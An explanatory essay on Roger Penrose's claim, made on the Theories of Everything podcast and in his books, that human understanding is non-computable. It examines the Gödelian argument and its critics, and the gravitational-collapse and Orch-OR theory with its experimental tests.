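# Roger Penrose on the Theories of Everything podcast: non-computability, consciousness and AI

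## The interviews and the ideas they rely on

On the podcast Theories of Everything, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding is not a computation, that it depends on a physical process missing from current quantum mechanics, and that today's AI therefore understands nothing. The process is the collapse of the quantum state, in which an object that quantum theory describes as a combination of alternatives (a superposition) ends up in just one of them. Penrose holds that gravity causes this collapse. The show's description of *Roger Penrose* (2025) combines the three claims in one sentence, which ends with "why today's AI can't truly understand."

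Penrose is an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics. The University of Oxford's *Roger Penrose* describes him as best known for his work on general relativity, black holes and the Big Bang. The host, Curt Jaimungal, has a degree in mathematical physics from the University of Toronto, and his show had 500,000 subscribers according to GBH's profile *Curt Jaimungal*. Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, developed a theory with Penrose of where in the brain the collapse might happen. According to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), the conventional opinion is that this theory is "almost certainly wrong".

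Penrose spends much more time on AI in the second full interview than in the first. Theories of Everything's *Sir Roger Penrose* (2024), released on 28 September, is mostly about twistors (Penrose's geometrical reformulation of space-time in terms of light rays) and wave-function collapse. He discusses AI for about two and a half minutes, from 1:16:35. The interview of 3 November 2025 has chapters on Gödel and understanding (24:32), gravitational collapse (37:32) and a critique of modern AI (50:05). These three chapters take up about 33 minutes of the nearly two-hour interview and follow the order of his argument.

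Penrose returned on 25 November 2025, according to the Theories of Everything episode list, for a conversation with the physicist Ivette Fuentes. The chapters of that episode, Theories of Everything's *ANNOUNCEMENT*, cover gravity, collapse and ways to test collapse models, but not AI. Jaimungal has also interviewed him outside the podcast, in a talk on quantum mechanics listed on a British ideas festival's page, IAI's *Roger Penrose*. Hameroff's long interview, Theories of Everything's *Stuart Hameroff on Penrose, Self-Similar Consciousness, and Time Travelling Free Will (technical)*, has a note dated 4 March 2021 and includes chapters on non-computability, Gödel's theorem and how one might falsify the theory. His conference talk, Theories of Everything's *Stuart Hameroff* (2024), appeared on the channel in March 2024.

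### Three lecture courses at Cambridge

Penrose came to Cambridge in the 1950s to do a doctorate in algebraic geometry. He has described several times how three courses outside his research set the direction of his later work. Hermann Bondi taught one on general relativity and cosmology, Paul Dirac taught one on quantum mechanics, and S. W. P. Steen taught one on mathematical logic, where Penrose learned about Turing machines and Gödel's theorem.

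Until then, Penrose would probably have thought that people are computers, "mainly because I couldn't think of anything else", he told an interviewer in a recording from the University of Oxford (2014). He had vaguely heard of Gödel's theorem and found it disturbing, since it seemed to show that some mathematical truths can never be proved. Steen's lectures gave him a different reading, in which the theorem concerns what one particular system of rules can prove. A person who trusts that system has grounds for accepting a further statement that the system cannot prove. Penrose concluded that something in the brain was not computational.

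Dirac supplied the other half in his first lecture, where he used a piece of chalk to explain superposition. If the chalk can be here or there, quantum mechanics also allows a state that combines the two. Penrose's mind wandered just as Dirac explained why nobody sees chalk in such a state. He remembered something about energy, and he says the question has "worried me ever since". He came to suspect that this gap in physics had to do with conscious thought, though he describes the idea as vague.

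It stayed vague for decades, until he heard the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Edward Fredkin in a radio broadcast. As he recalled in an interview for a University of Oxford series in 2012, Turing's centenary year, they imagined two computers that could exchange more while a person crossed the room than the human race had ever communicated. Penrose thought this followed well enough if thinking is computation, but he rejected that premise. He turned a popular physics book he had meant to write in retirement into *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and the longer *Shadows of the Mind* followed in 1994.

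Penrose seems to have told the story of Steen's lectures on the podcast too. A listener's blog post, *Curt Jaimungal Talking With Roger Penrose* (2024), mentions them. According to the machine-generated summary in Summyt's *Roger Penrose*, he also discussed his graduate studies, computability and Gödel when talking about AI.

### Computation, proof and Gödel's two theorems

Turing published his definition of computation in 1936. He imagined a machine that moves along an endless tape, one square at a time, and reads or writes symbols according to a finite table of rules. For example, two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. In the 2012 interview, Penrose describes a Turing machine as an ordinary laptop idealised so that it has unlimited storage, never wears out and never makes a mistake. A computation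 is any procedure that such a machine could carry out, and a task is non-computable if no Turing machine could perform it.

Penrose uses "non-computable" to describe what no algorithm can work out, though people often take it to mean "random" or "unpredictable". When Jordan Peterson made that connection in Petersonsphere's *Asking a Theoretical Physicist About the Physics of Consciousness*, Penrose answered with a problem about tiles. Given a finite set of shapes, each made of equal squares joined edge to edge, can copies of them cover the whole plane without gaps or overlaps? Each set has a definite yes or no answer that doesn't depend on chance, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm gives the right answer for every set.

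If every set of shapes that covers the plane could do so in a repeating pattern, a machine could settle each case by trying larger and larger patches until it found either a block that repeats or a region that the shapes cannot fill. Some sets, however, cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and for those the search never ends. Non-computability is a property of the whole infinite family of questions, because for any single set of shapes, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct.

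A formal system F consists of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. For example, one small system has the axiom "0 is even" and the rule that "n + 2 is even" follows from "n is even". The proof that 4 is even takes three lines, and a computer can check each one without using the meaning of "even". This system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency, which requires only that a system never prove both a statement and its negation. Adding "7 is even" as an axiom would make this system unsound but leave it consistent, because its rules never yield a statement of the form "n is not even".

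The statements that matter most for Penrose are Π1-sentences (read "pi-one"), each of which states that some particular computation never halts. One of his examples, still unproved when he used it in 2012, is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception, so the conjecture is true if and only if the program never stops. Running the computation for long enough will expose any false Π1-sentence, because the computation will halt, but establishing a true one requires a proof.

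Turing showed that no machine can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It follows that no sound formal system can prove every true Π1-sentence. If one could, a machine could run any given program while searching the system's proofs one by one for a proof that the program never halts. Either the program would halt or the search would find a proof, so the machine could determine whether any given program halts, contradicting Turing's result.

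Kurt Gödel had proved a sharper result in 1931. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned "this formula has a proof in F" into a statement about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G(F), now called the Gödel sentence of F, that is true exactly when G(F) has no proof in F. The theorems apply only if F contains the modest amount of arithmetic needed to work through any finite computation.

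The first incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, F cannot prove G(F). Since the unprovability of G(F) is just what G(F) states, G(F) is in that case true. If F is also sound, it cannot prove the negation of G(F) either, so the question stays open within F. (Gödel assumed a condition between consistency and soundness for this second half. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence for which consistency is enough.)

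The second incompleteness theorem is that if F is consistent, F cannot prove the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "F is consistent".

To prove the first theorem, suppose that F proves G(F). That proof is a finite object, and F has enough arithmetic to verify that it exists. F therefore also proves "F has a proof of G(F)", which amounts to the negation of G(F), so F is inconsistent. The second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside F. If F could prove its own consistency, it could also prove G(F), which the first theorem rules out.

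The sentence "F is consistent" is a Π1-sentence, since it means that a search through all of F's proofs for a contradiction never ends. Penrose often uses this sentence in place of G(F). In the 2012 interview he says informally that from any set of rules he can construct a statement that the rules cannot prove, and that is true provided the rules never prove that two equals three. The statement's unprovability also depends on this condition, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence.

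The second theorem also gives a less artificial example of a system that is consistent but not sound. If F is consistent, adding the axiom "F is inconsistent" creates no contradiction, because a contradiction would amount to a proof in F that F is consistent, which the theorem rules out. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, but its new axiom is false.

### Four positions on mind and computation

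In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose describes four views of the mind, labelled A to D. According to A, all thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce conscious awareness. According to B, the brain's physical action produces awareness, and a computer could fully simulate that action, but the simulation would not be aware. According to C, Penrose's own view, the brain's physical action produces awareness, and no computation can even simulate that action properly. According to D, science cannot explain awareness in any terms, physical or computational.

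Under B, a perfect simulation of a mathematician would produce the same theorems but feel nothing, whereas under C no such simulation is possible. If C is right, a machine's lack of awareness should in principle show in what it can do. Penrose argued along these lines in the University of Oxford interview. He rejected the view that consciousness accompanies brain activity without affecting it, and held that it evolved because it does something useful. He rejected D just as firmly, saying that what goes on in our heads does not come "mystically from outside".

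Penrose reaches C through a chain of claims, each of which can fail on its own. He starts with understanding, by which he means grasping why something is so, and argues that Gödel's theorem shows human understanding of mathematics is not computable. This argument covers only part of what people mean by "consciousness". He told Peterson that he had nothing to offer on the perception of the colour green, and that he concentrates on mathematical proof because there he "can say something about it". He connects understanding to awareness by appealing to ordinary usage, since nobody would normally say that a device understands something without being aware of it. If the inference from Gödel fails, gravity may still collapse quantum states, but Penrose loses his main reason for looking for that collapse in the brain.

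If the argument succeeds, some physical law at work in the brain must be non-computable, because the brain is a physical object. A believer in D could accept the result about understanding but reject this step. Penrose also considers the possibility that known physics already goes beyond computation, since the equations of Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Schrödinger use continuous quantities, while computers work in discrete bits. He thinks this is unlikely to be the answer, because a discrete simulation can come close enough to the continuous original.

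Penrose therefore looks for a gap in physics, and he picks the one he had been puzzling over since Dirac's chalk example. Between measurements, a quantum state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. At a measurement, physicists switch to a different rule, under which the state collapses, or jumps to one outcome. Penrose regards the two procedures as strictly inconsistent. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*, he is quoted as calling the problem of making sense of quantum mechanics "the most likely place" for the missing physics. He is still working on it. *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality* (Penrose, 2026) starts from the idea that collapse is a gravitational effect.

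Penrose makes this choice by elimination, which does not show that collapse is non-computable. Standard quantum mechanics treats the outcome of a collapse as random, and Penrose told Peterson that adding randomness to a computer does not give the kind of non-computability he needs. A correct theory of collapse could turn out to be random, or entirely computable. In 2012 he said only that with such a theory "we might see that it's a non computational process".

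The brain must also have some part that can exploit the collapse. Hameroff proposed microtubules, which are hollow protein tubes in a cell's internal skeleton. Penrose recalls in Closer To Truth's *Roger Penrose and Me* that he had never heard of them, but he saw "a reasonable chance" that they could preserve quantum effects for long enough. Biological evidence could disprove Hameroff's proposal without disproving the rest of the theory, and according to Summyt's account of the 2024 interview, Penrose is open to other structures.

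Penrose concludes that computers lack understanding because they only carry out computations, and that AI software running on them lacks it too. This conclusion depends only on his first claim, the one about understanding, so it would stand even if he were wrong about gravity and microtubules. He allows that someone might build a conscious device out of inanimate materials, but he thinks it would have to use the missing physics, and he would not call it a computer.

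## The argument from Gödel that understanding is not computable

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published the argument that Penrose relies on in 1961, in a paper called "Minds, Machines and Gödel". Lucas held that whatever machine someone offers as a model of the mind, a person can find a truth that the machine cannot prove. Penrose revived the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind*, and the 2025 podcast interview has a chapter on it. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, gives a compact written version, which deals only with Π1-sentences (claims that a computation never halts). It can be set out in five steps:

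1. Suppose that an algorithm A captures every kind of argument by which people can, in principle, establish Π1-sentences. A might work by checking proofs in a formal system F and answering "yes" when a proof is correct.
2. We trust A. When A answers "yes" to a Π1-sentence, we take the sentence to be true.
3. Anyone who trusts A has equally good reason to trust a further Π1-sentence, G, which states that F is consistent. Nobody would trust an inconsistent F.
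4. By Gödel's theorem, A cannot establish G.
5. People can therefore establish a Π1-sentence that A cannot, so A did not capture all their methods.

A could be any algorithm, so Penrose concludes that none captures human mathematical understanding. Adding G to A doesn't help, because the enlarged algorithm has a new G.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there is wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail. Critics accept step 4, which is a theorem, but disagree about what is wrong with the rest. Some object that humans make mistakes, and others deny that we could know which algorithm we are. The most common objection is to step 3, which infers knowledge of G from trust in F.

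### Goodstein's theorem

Penrose's favourite example of people understanding more than a formal system can prove is a theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. It concerns sequences that start with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. To get the next number, you change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. You then write the result in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on, raising the base by one each time.

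Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the first step gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. This 3 is now the base, so it becomes 4, and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. From here the number is smaller than the base, so changing the base has no effect and each step lowers the number by 1. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

If the sequence starts from 4, which is 2², the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, so the next number is 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41, followed by 60 and 83. The sequence keeps growing for an enormously long time, but it too reaches 0, after a number of steps with more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

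The proof uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Replacing the base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal, turns 4, 26, 41 and 60 into ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 and ω²·2 + ω·2. Raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, since every base becomes ω, but subtracting 1 always makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the original sequence must end at 0.

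Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove the theorem. It can prove that the sequence from any particular starting number, such as 4, reaches 0, but not that every sequence does. Penrose argues that people with little mathematical training can grasp what the theorem means, and that mathematical understanding makes it easy to see that it is true.

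Stronger formal systems can prove it, however. The standard axioms of set theory are enough for the argument with ordinals, and a computer can check that proof line by line. The example therefore shows that people are not limited to Peano arithmetic, but computers aren't limited to it either. No single theorem could show more than this, because for any truth that people discover there is a sound formal system that proves it, if only by having it as an axiom. (Goodstein's theorem isn't a Π1-sentence either, since it states that certain computations always do halt.)

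### Errors, complexity and ignorance

Penrose discusses three objections in the foreword. One is that human mathematicians make mistakes, so a theorem about consistent systems may not apply to them. Penrose replies that mistakes are correctable, and that he is concerned with the ideal of correct proof against which mathematicians measure their work. He regards mathematical truth as absolute and external to us, and in *Shadows of the Mind* he pictures it as a world of its own, alongside the physical and mental worlds.

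Much less than that is needed. In a reply to critics of the book, Penrose (1996) points out that the argument only requires Π1-sentences to be true or false independently of us. This is a modest assumption, since a computation either halts or it doesn't.

Penrose's reply about errors shifts the argument from actual mathematicians to ideal ones. He considers whether real mathematicians could be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, and grants that this may seem "not unreasonable". He then asks how computational beings could come to approximate a non-computable ideal. But a simple program can approximate one. It runs a computation while outputting the answer "this never halts", and changes that answer if the computation halts. For every Π1-sentence, the program eventually settles on the right answer, although there is no general way to tell when it has done so.

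Another objection is that the algorithm behind human mathematics would be far too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. Penrose thinks size is irrelevant in principle. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes involves multiplying all the primes up to some size, and it works even if the product is too long to write out in the observable universe.

Complexity also matters, though, because a person has to judge whether the algorithm is sound. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose argued that we could examine F's axioms and rules of proof, and that mathematicians would be unlikely to rely on rules they found dubious. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) objects that a brain simulation or neural network has no neat list of axioms to examine. Logicians can convert such a program into an equivalent formal system, but a single "rule" of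 that system may be as complicated as the whole program.

Penrose gives more weight to the objection that we don't know our own algorithm, which was also Gödel's reservation. Gödel allowed that the mind might be equivalent to a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning". Penrose replies that natural selection could not have produced such an algorithm, because it would have to be able to handle things like Goodstein's theorem, which were of no use to our remote ancestors.

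This reply isn't very convincing. Penrose thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which people later applied to mathematics. A computationalist can say the same about a general capacity to learn and reason. Penrose could reject that explanation only by assuming that no computation has such a capacity, which is what he set out to prove.

Penrose has another reply, based on an imaginary robot mathematician. Its makers might use neural networks and simulated evolution, and end up with a program too complicated for anyone to follow. He argues that they would still know the procedures that produced it, so in principle they could construct the corresponding formal system. But they would need to know that the system is sound, as well as what it is. Gödel had noticed this difference, according to the logician Hao Wang's record of their conversations. He said that if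 a theorem-proving computer did match human mathematical intuition, we would not know both its exact specification and that it was correct.

Penrose concedes that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible, but asks whether it is plausible. That is a fair question, but his case against computation then depends on a judgement of likelihood, which Gödel's theorem does not settle.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

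A person can use Gödel's theorem to show that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this too, because it has enough arithmetic to formalize Gödel's reasoning. To assert G(F) itself, a person has to know that F is consistent, and the theorem gives no way to find that out.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 against Ernest Nagel and James Newman, who had published a similar argument before Lucas. Putnam pointed out that the machine can prove the conditional too. The machine can't prove its Gödel sentence, but the person can't either without a proof that the machine is consistent, and such a proof is unlikely to be available for a very complicated machine.

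In *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, the computer scientist Aaronson points out that someone who claims to "see" that G(F) is true is really claiming to see that F is consistent, because the two statements are equivalent. Aaronson asks whether people can see this only for Peano arithmetic, or also for set theory, or even for set theory with much stronger axioms. He also asks about systems that people believed to be consistent but that turned out not to be. One such system was Gottlob Frege's foundation for arithmetic, in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction.

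Aaronson adds that if we let a computer assume F's consistency, as Penrose in effect lets people do, the computer can also prove G(F), using "F is consistent" as an extra axiom. The enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. A person can assert it only by trusting the enlarged system, and a computer can again add the corresponding axiom, so repeating the step does not by itself give the person an advantage over the computer.

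The Harvard philosopher Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows that knowing a system is consistent can require knowing that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, is true. He adds the hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. It can be written as a Π1-sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that a particular computation never halts. If the hypothesis were false, that computation would halt, Peano arithmetic could prove that it halts, and the enlarged system would contain a contradiction. If the hypothesis is true, all the system's axioms are true, so the system is consistent.

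Knowing whether this system is consistent therefore means knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which was a famous open problem when Koellner was writing. An ideal mathematician who could tell whether any given system is consistent could settle every Π1-sentence, which no machine can do. Koellner argues that anyone who starts by crediting the human mind with that ability has assumed the conclusion.

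Penrose can answer that he only needs to know that the system we actually use is consistent. He maintains that believing the results we get from a system commits us to believing that the system is sound. This is reasonable for Peano arithmetic, whose axioms mathematicians can read and accept, but less so for a system that describes the workings of a brain. A person could find each theorem convincing as it came up without having seen the rules that generate them, and so have no view on whether those rules are consistent.

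Penrose finds this picture hard to believe. He thinks mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", not following some unfathomable algorithm, so their methods ought to be knowable. Much of the dispute depends on this claim. Penrose's argument would succeed if people could make all their methods of proof explicit and see that those methods are sound. But the claim that people can do this is about psychology, and Gödel's theorem does not support it.

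Other critics have found the same gap in the argument. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that Gödel's theorem allows that we may be machines, so long as we cannot tell which machine. Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford built on this in 1998, arguing that we must know a system is consistent before we can know that its Gödel sentence is true, and that people cannot prove their own consistency.

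The Stanford logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, is an interesting opponent because he too doesn't believe that mathematicians work like machines. He found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, which Penrose accepted, but Penrose maintained that they didn't undermine his main argument. On the gap, Feferman cited the logician George Boolos's cautious reading of Gödel's theorem, under which computationalism could still be true, provided that some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable for people.

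Koellner makes Benacerraf's possibility mathematically precise with a formal theory that combines arithmetic with axioms about truth and about what an ideal human mind can prove. The axioms favor Penrose because they assume that the ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic, never proves anything false, and knows what it knows. William Reinhardt proved that these axioms are consistent with the ideal mind having exactly the same mathematical output as some Turing machine. Timothy Carlson later proved that the mind can even know that it matches some machine. The axioms only rule out the mind knowing which machine it matches.

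These results mean that nobody can derive Penrose's conclusion from those axioms alone. They support a weaker conclusion, which Penrose stated in *Shadows of the Mind*, that mathematicians are not using a "knowably sound" algorithm. Chalmers accepts it, and Penrose observes that none of the nine commentators he was answering had disputed it. Mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound.

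### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them. Both might be true.

Let K be everything an ideal human mind can prove, and assume that all of it is true. If no formal system proves exactly the statements in K, then the mind surpasses every machine. If some formal system does, it is sound, so by Gödel's theorem there is an arithmetical truth that it can neither prove nor disprove. Since that system proves everything in K, no human can prove that truth either.

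Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and in Koellner's formal theory it is a theorem. Gödel believed that the first alternative is true and the second false, which is close to Penrose's view, but he did not think he could prove this. He expected a proof once logicians had resolved the paradoxes that arise when concepts such as truth are applied to themselves.

### "Suppose I am F"

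Penrose's second argument, also from *Shadows of the Mind*, tries to avoid having to know that F is sound. He starts by supposing "I am F", meaning that F contains every method of proof available to humans. Because my methods of proof are sound, F must then be sound too. So must F′, the system that consists of F plus the statement "I am F", since adding a true statement to a sound system keeps it sound. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have worked out that G(F′) is true using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, both of which F′ contains. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so I am not F.

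The soundness of F follows from the supposition here, so nobody has to inspect F. Chalmers found this argument much more interesting than the first, and thought that other commentators had missed it. He traced the contradiction to the assumption that I know with certainty that I am sound, and argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a computer.

To show this, he constructs a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". Suppose I can do basic arithmetic and logic, know what I believe, and am certain that my beliefs are consistent. If I believed the sentence, I would also believe that I believed it, which contradicts what it states, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. Since I am certain they are consistent, I conclude that I don't believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so I now believe it, which is a contradiction. Since no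 step assumes that I am a computer, Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption.

Penrose answers that a reasoner can trust itself if it limits the kind of statement it asserts. He imagines one that asserts only true Π1-sentences. It can privately reflect that all its assertions are true without contradiction, because Chalmers' sentence is not a Π1-sentence and the reasoner never has to assert it. This shows that self-trust isn't always contradictory. But the second argument also involves reasoning about what "I" can prove and whether it is true, so it was still unclear whether any consistent theory would allow all its steps.

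In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) tested this with a theory called DTK, in which "true" and "provable" can apply to sentences that themselves contain those words. This easily produces paradoxes like "this sentence is false". DTK avoids them by separating determinate sentences, which are definitely true or false, from the rest. Penrose's argument is invalid in this theory. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but it can neither prove nor refute either half. Koellner also gives reasons to think no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

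Another negative result, from *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, is that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. There is a theory in which Penrose's general strategy does yield a sound argument, but it relies on a feature the paper calls pathological.

In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), the philosophers Corradini and Galvan partly defend Penrose. Koellner objects to two steps in which Penrose derives a sentence and then treats it as true or known, because the sentences are not determinate. Corradini and Galvan make both steps legitimate by interpreting the sentences as statements about arithmetic, which are determinate. They can then prove that if a formal system matches everything people can know in arithmetic, people know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive.

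This is less than Penrose needs, since his argument was about Π1-sentences, which are statements of arithmetic. In a later paper, *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), Corradini and Galvan allow that a machine might even prove statements of arithmetic that are beyond human knowledge, though people could then never know that the machine was consistent.

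## Objective reduction and the Orch-OR theory of consciousness

Penrose looks for non-computable physics in the measurement problem, the conflict between two ways a quantum state changes. The state changes smoothly under the Schrödinger equation, which determines every later state exactly, but it jumps at a measurement, and the rule for measurements gives only the probability of each outcome.

The conflict arises because a measuring device is made of atoms, which should also obey the Schrödinger equation. If a detector measures a particle that is in a superposition of two places, then according to the equation the detector also enters a superposition, of having registered the particle in one place and having registered it in the other. The same goes for a person who reads the detector. The equation never reduces the superposition to a single result, yet people only see one.

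*Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) reviews the usual responses to the measurement problem. In the Copenhagen interpretation of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, the quantum state is a tool for calculating probabilities, so the jump to a single outcome is only a change in what an observer knows. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, there is no jump, and every outcome happens in its own branch of reality. Other physicists appeal to decoherence, the loss of usable superposition through contact with the surroundings. Decoherence explains why the detector's two states no longer interfere, but not why only one of them is real.

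Penrose agrees that many worlds follow if the Schrödinger equation is always exactly right. He considers this absurd and concludes that the equation is only approximate. In his view, collapse is a physical event that happens whether or not anyone is measuring. This idea is called objective reduction ("reduction" is another word for collapse).

### How long a superposition lasts

Mass curves space-time, so an object in a superposition of two places should produce a superposition of two differently curved space-times. Penrose argues that there is no exact way to match up the points of one with the points of the other, and so no single definition of how the combined state changes over time. This makes the state's energy uncertain. Unstable things such as radioactive nuclei also have an uncertain energy, and the larger the uncertainty, the shorter they last. Penrose applies the same rule to superpositions:

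τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ is the average time before collapse. Like the half-life of a radioactive atom, it doesn't determine when any particular collapse happens. The constant ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. If the alternatives are one object in two slightly different places, E_G is the energy needed to pull two coinciding copies of the object that far apart against their gravitational attraction. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier derived a similar formula in a different way.

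According to Hameroff and Penrose, a single isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Collapse after 25 milliseconds, one cycle of a 40-hertz brain rhythm, requires an E_G of 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ divided by 0.025, or about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. That is roughly a trillionth of the thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose argue that E_G doesn't have to match thermal energies, because it is an uncertainty in energy and doesn't exert a force.

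The formula gives the average time of collapse, but not which alternative survives. Any non-computable process would have to be in that choice.

### The search for radiation from collapse

Penrose has never written down equations for how collapse unfolds, but Diósi has. In his version, collapse acts like constant random noise that jostles every particle. Jostled charges give off radiation, so experimenters can look for that radiation without putting anything large into a superposition.

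The expected amount of radiation depends on a length R₀, over which the mass of each nucleus is spread out. A smaller R₀ means more radiation. Penrose's writings suggest setting R₀ to the natural spread in a nucleus's position, which is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres in a cold germanium crystal.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, ran a germanium detector for about 62 days under the Gran Sasso mountains in Italy, where the rock blocks most cosmic rays. They counted 576 events in the energy range they analysed, while their simulation of known radioactivity predicted 506. With Penrose's value for R₀, their formula predicts about 140,000 additional events. They concluded with 95% probability that R₀ is greater than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, more than ten times Penrose's value, and wrote that his proposal "in the present formulation,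 is ruled out".

Several members of the team, including Diósi, have since narrowed that conclusion. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, explain that the experiment excluded Diósi's equations combined with Penrose's choice of R₀. Penrose's formula for the collapse time, taken alone, predicts no radiation and "was not tested at all". They report that the dark-matter detector XENONnT has since raised the lower limit on R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, but this result also assumes Diósi's kind of noise.

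The philosopher McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, describes how Penrose avoids the problem. In Diósi's model collapse is gradual, but for Penrose it is instantaneous and retroactive, so once it happens, the particle has always been fairly well localised. It never gets a sudden kick, so it shouldn't radiate much. McQueen finds the idea interesting but notes that it lacks exact mathematical details. Until someone supplies them, radiation experiments can't count for or against Penrose's version.

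A direct test would be to put a heavy enough object into a superposition and time its collapse. Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms. Donadi and colleagues calculate that its superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. It is difficult to keep heat and other disturbances from destroying the superposition first, and Curceanu and colleagues write that the test still needs better laboratory techniques.

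### From collapse to a conscious moment

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR, combines Penrose's formula for collapse, and his claim that the outcome is non-computable, with Hameroff's work on microtubules. Hameroff had been describing microtubules as tiny classical computers since the 1980s, and he also contributed the idea that anaesthetics work by disrupting them. The two began working together in the early 1990s.

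Each microtubule is 25 nanometres wide and consists of copies of a protein called tubulin. A neuron contains about a billion tubulins. In the theory, each tubulin has one of two electric or magnetic orientations, so it can store one bit, and neighbouring tubulins influence each other. Signals arriving at the neuron's synapses set the starting pattern of orientations.

The tubulins then enter a superposition of both orientations, which spreads through many microtubules and into neighbouring neurons through direct connections called gap junctions. While the superposition lasts, it follows the Schrödinger equation, much as in a quantum computer. Each change of orientation shifts atomic nuclei by about their own width, so E_G grows as more tubulins join the superposition.

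The superposition has to stay isolated from its surroundings until it reaches the threshold. If stray molecules become involved, their mass can trigger the collapse early, and their random behaviour hides any non-random element in the outcome. If the isolation lasts, the state collapses after a time of about ħ/E_G, and Hameroff and Penrose identify this event with a moment of consciousness. They think collapses elsewhere in nature involve only "proto-consciousness", without meaning or thought.

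In standard quantum theory the outcome is random, but in Orch-OR some unknown law selects it in a way no computer could reproduce. The selected tubulin states then affect whether neurons fire and how strong their synapses become. Penrose thinks this has to happen across large areas of the brain at once, since an occasional non-computable event in a single cell would be of little use.

A rough calculation shows how much of the brain this would involve. Moving a carbon nucleus by its own radius gives an E_G of about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon atoms, so it contributes roughly 10⁻⁴³ joules. Reaching 4 × 10⁻³³ joules therefore takes tens of billions of tubulins. McQueen gives Hameroff and Penrose's own figure as 2 × 10¹⁰. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, those tubulins occupy 20,000 neurons. McQueen also reports that a version of Orch-OR using Diósi's equations,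 with an R₀ large enough to fit the Gran Sasso data, would need 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, about four million times as many as a brain has.

Since τ is only an average, collapses would come at irregular intervals, which doesn't fit the steady 40-hertz rhythm well. In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose suggested instead that the rhythm comes from microtubules vibrating at slightly different high frequencies, such as 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, and that consciousness follows the 40-hertz difference between them. A superposition would then need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second.

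This makes isolation much easier, but collapsing 250,000 times sooner requires 250,000 times as much E_G. Under the earlier assumptions, that means about 5 × 10¹⁵ tubulins in five billion neurons, all in one quantum state.

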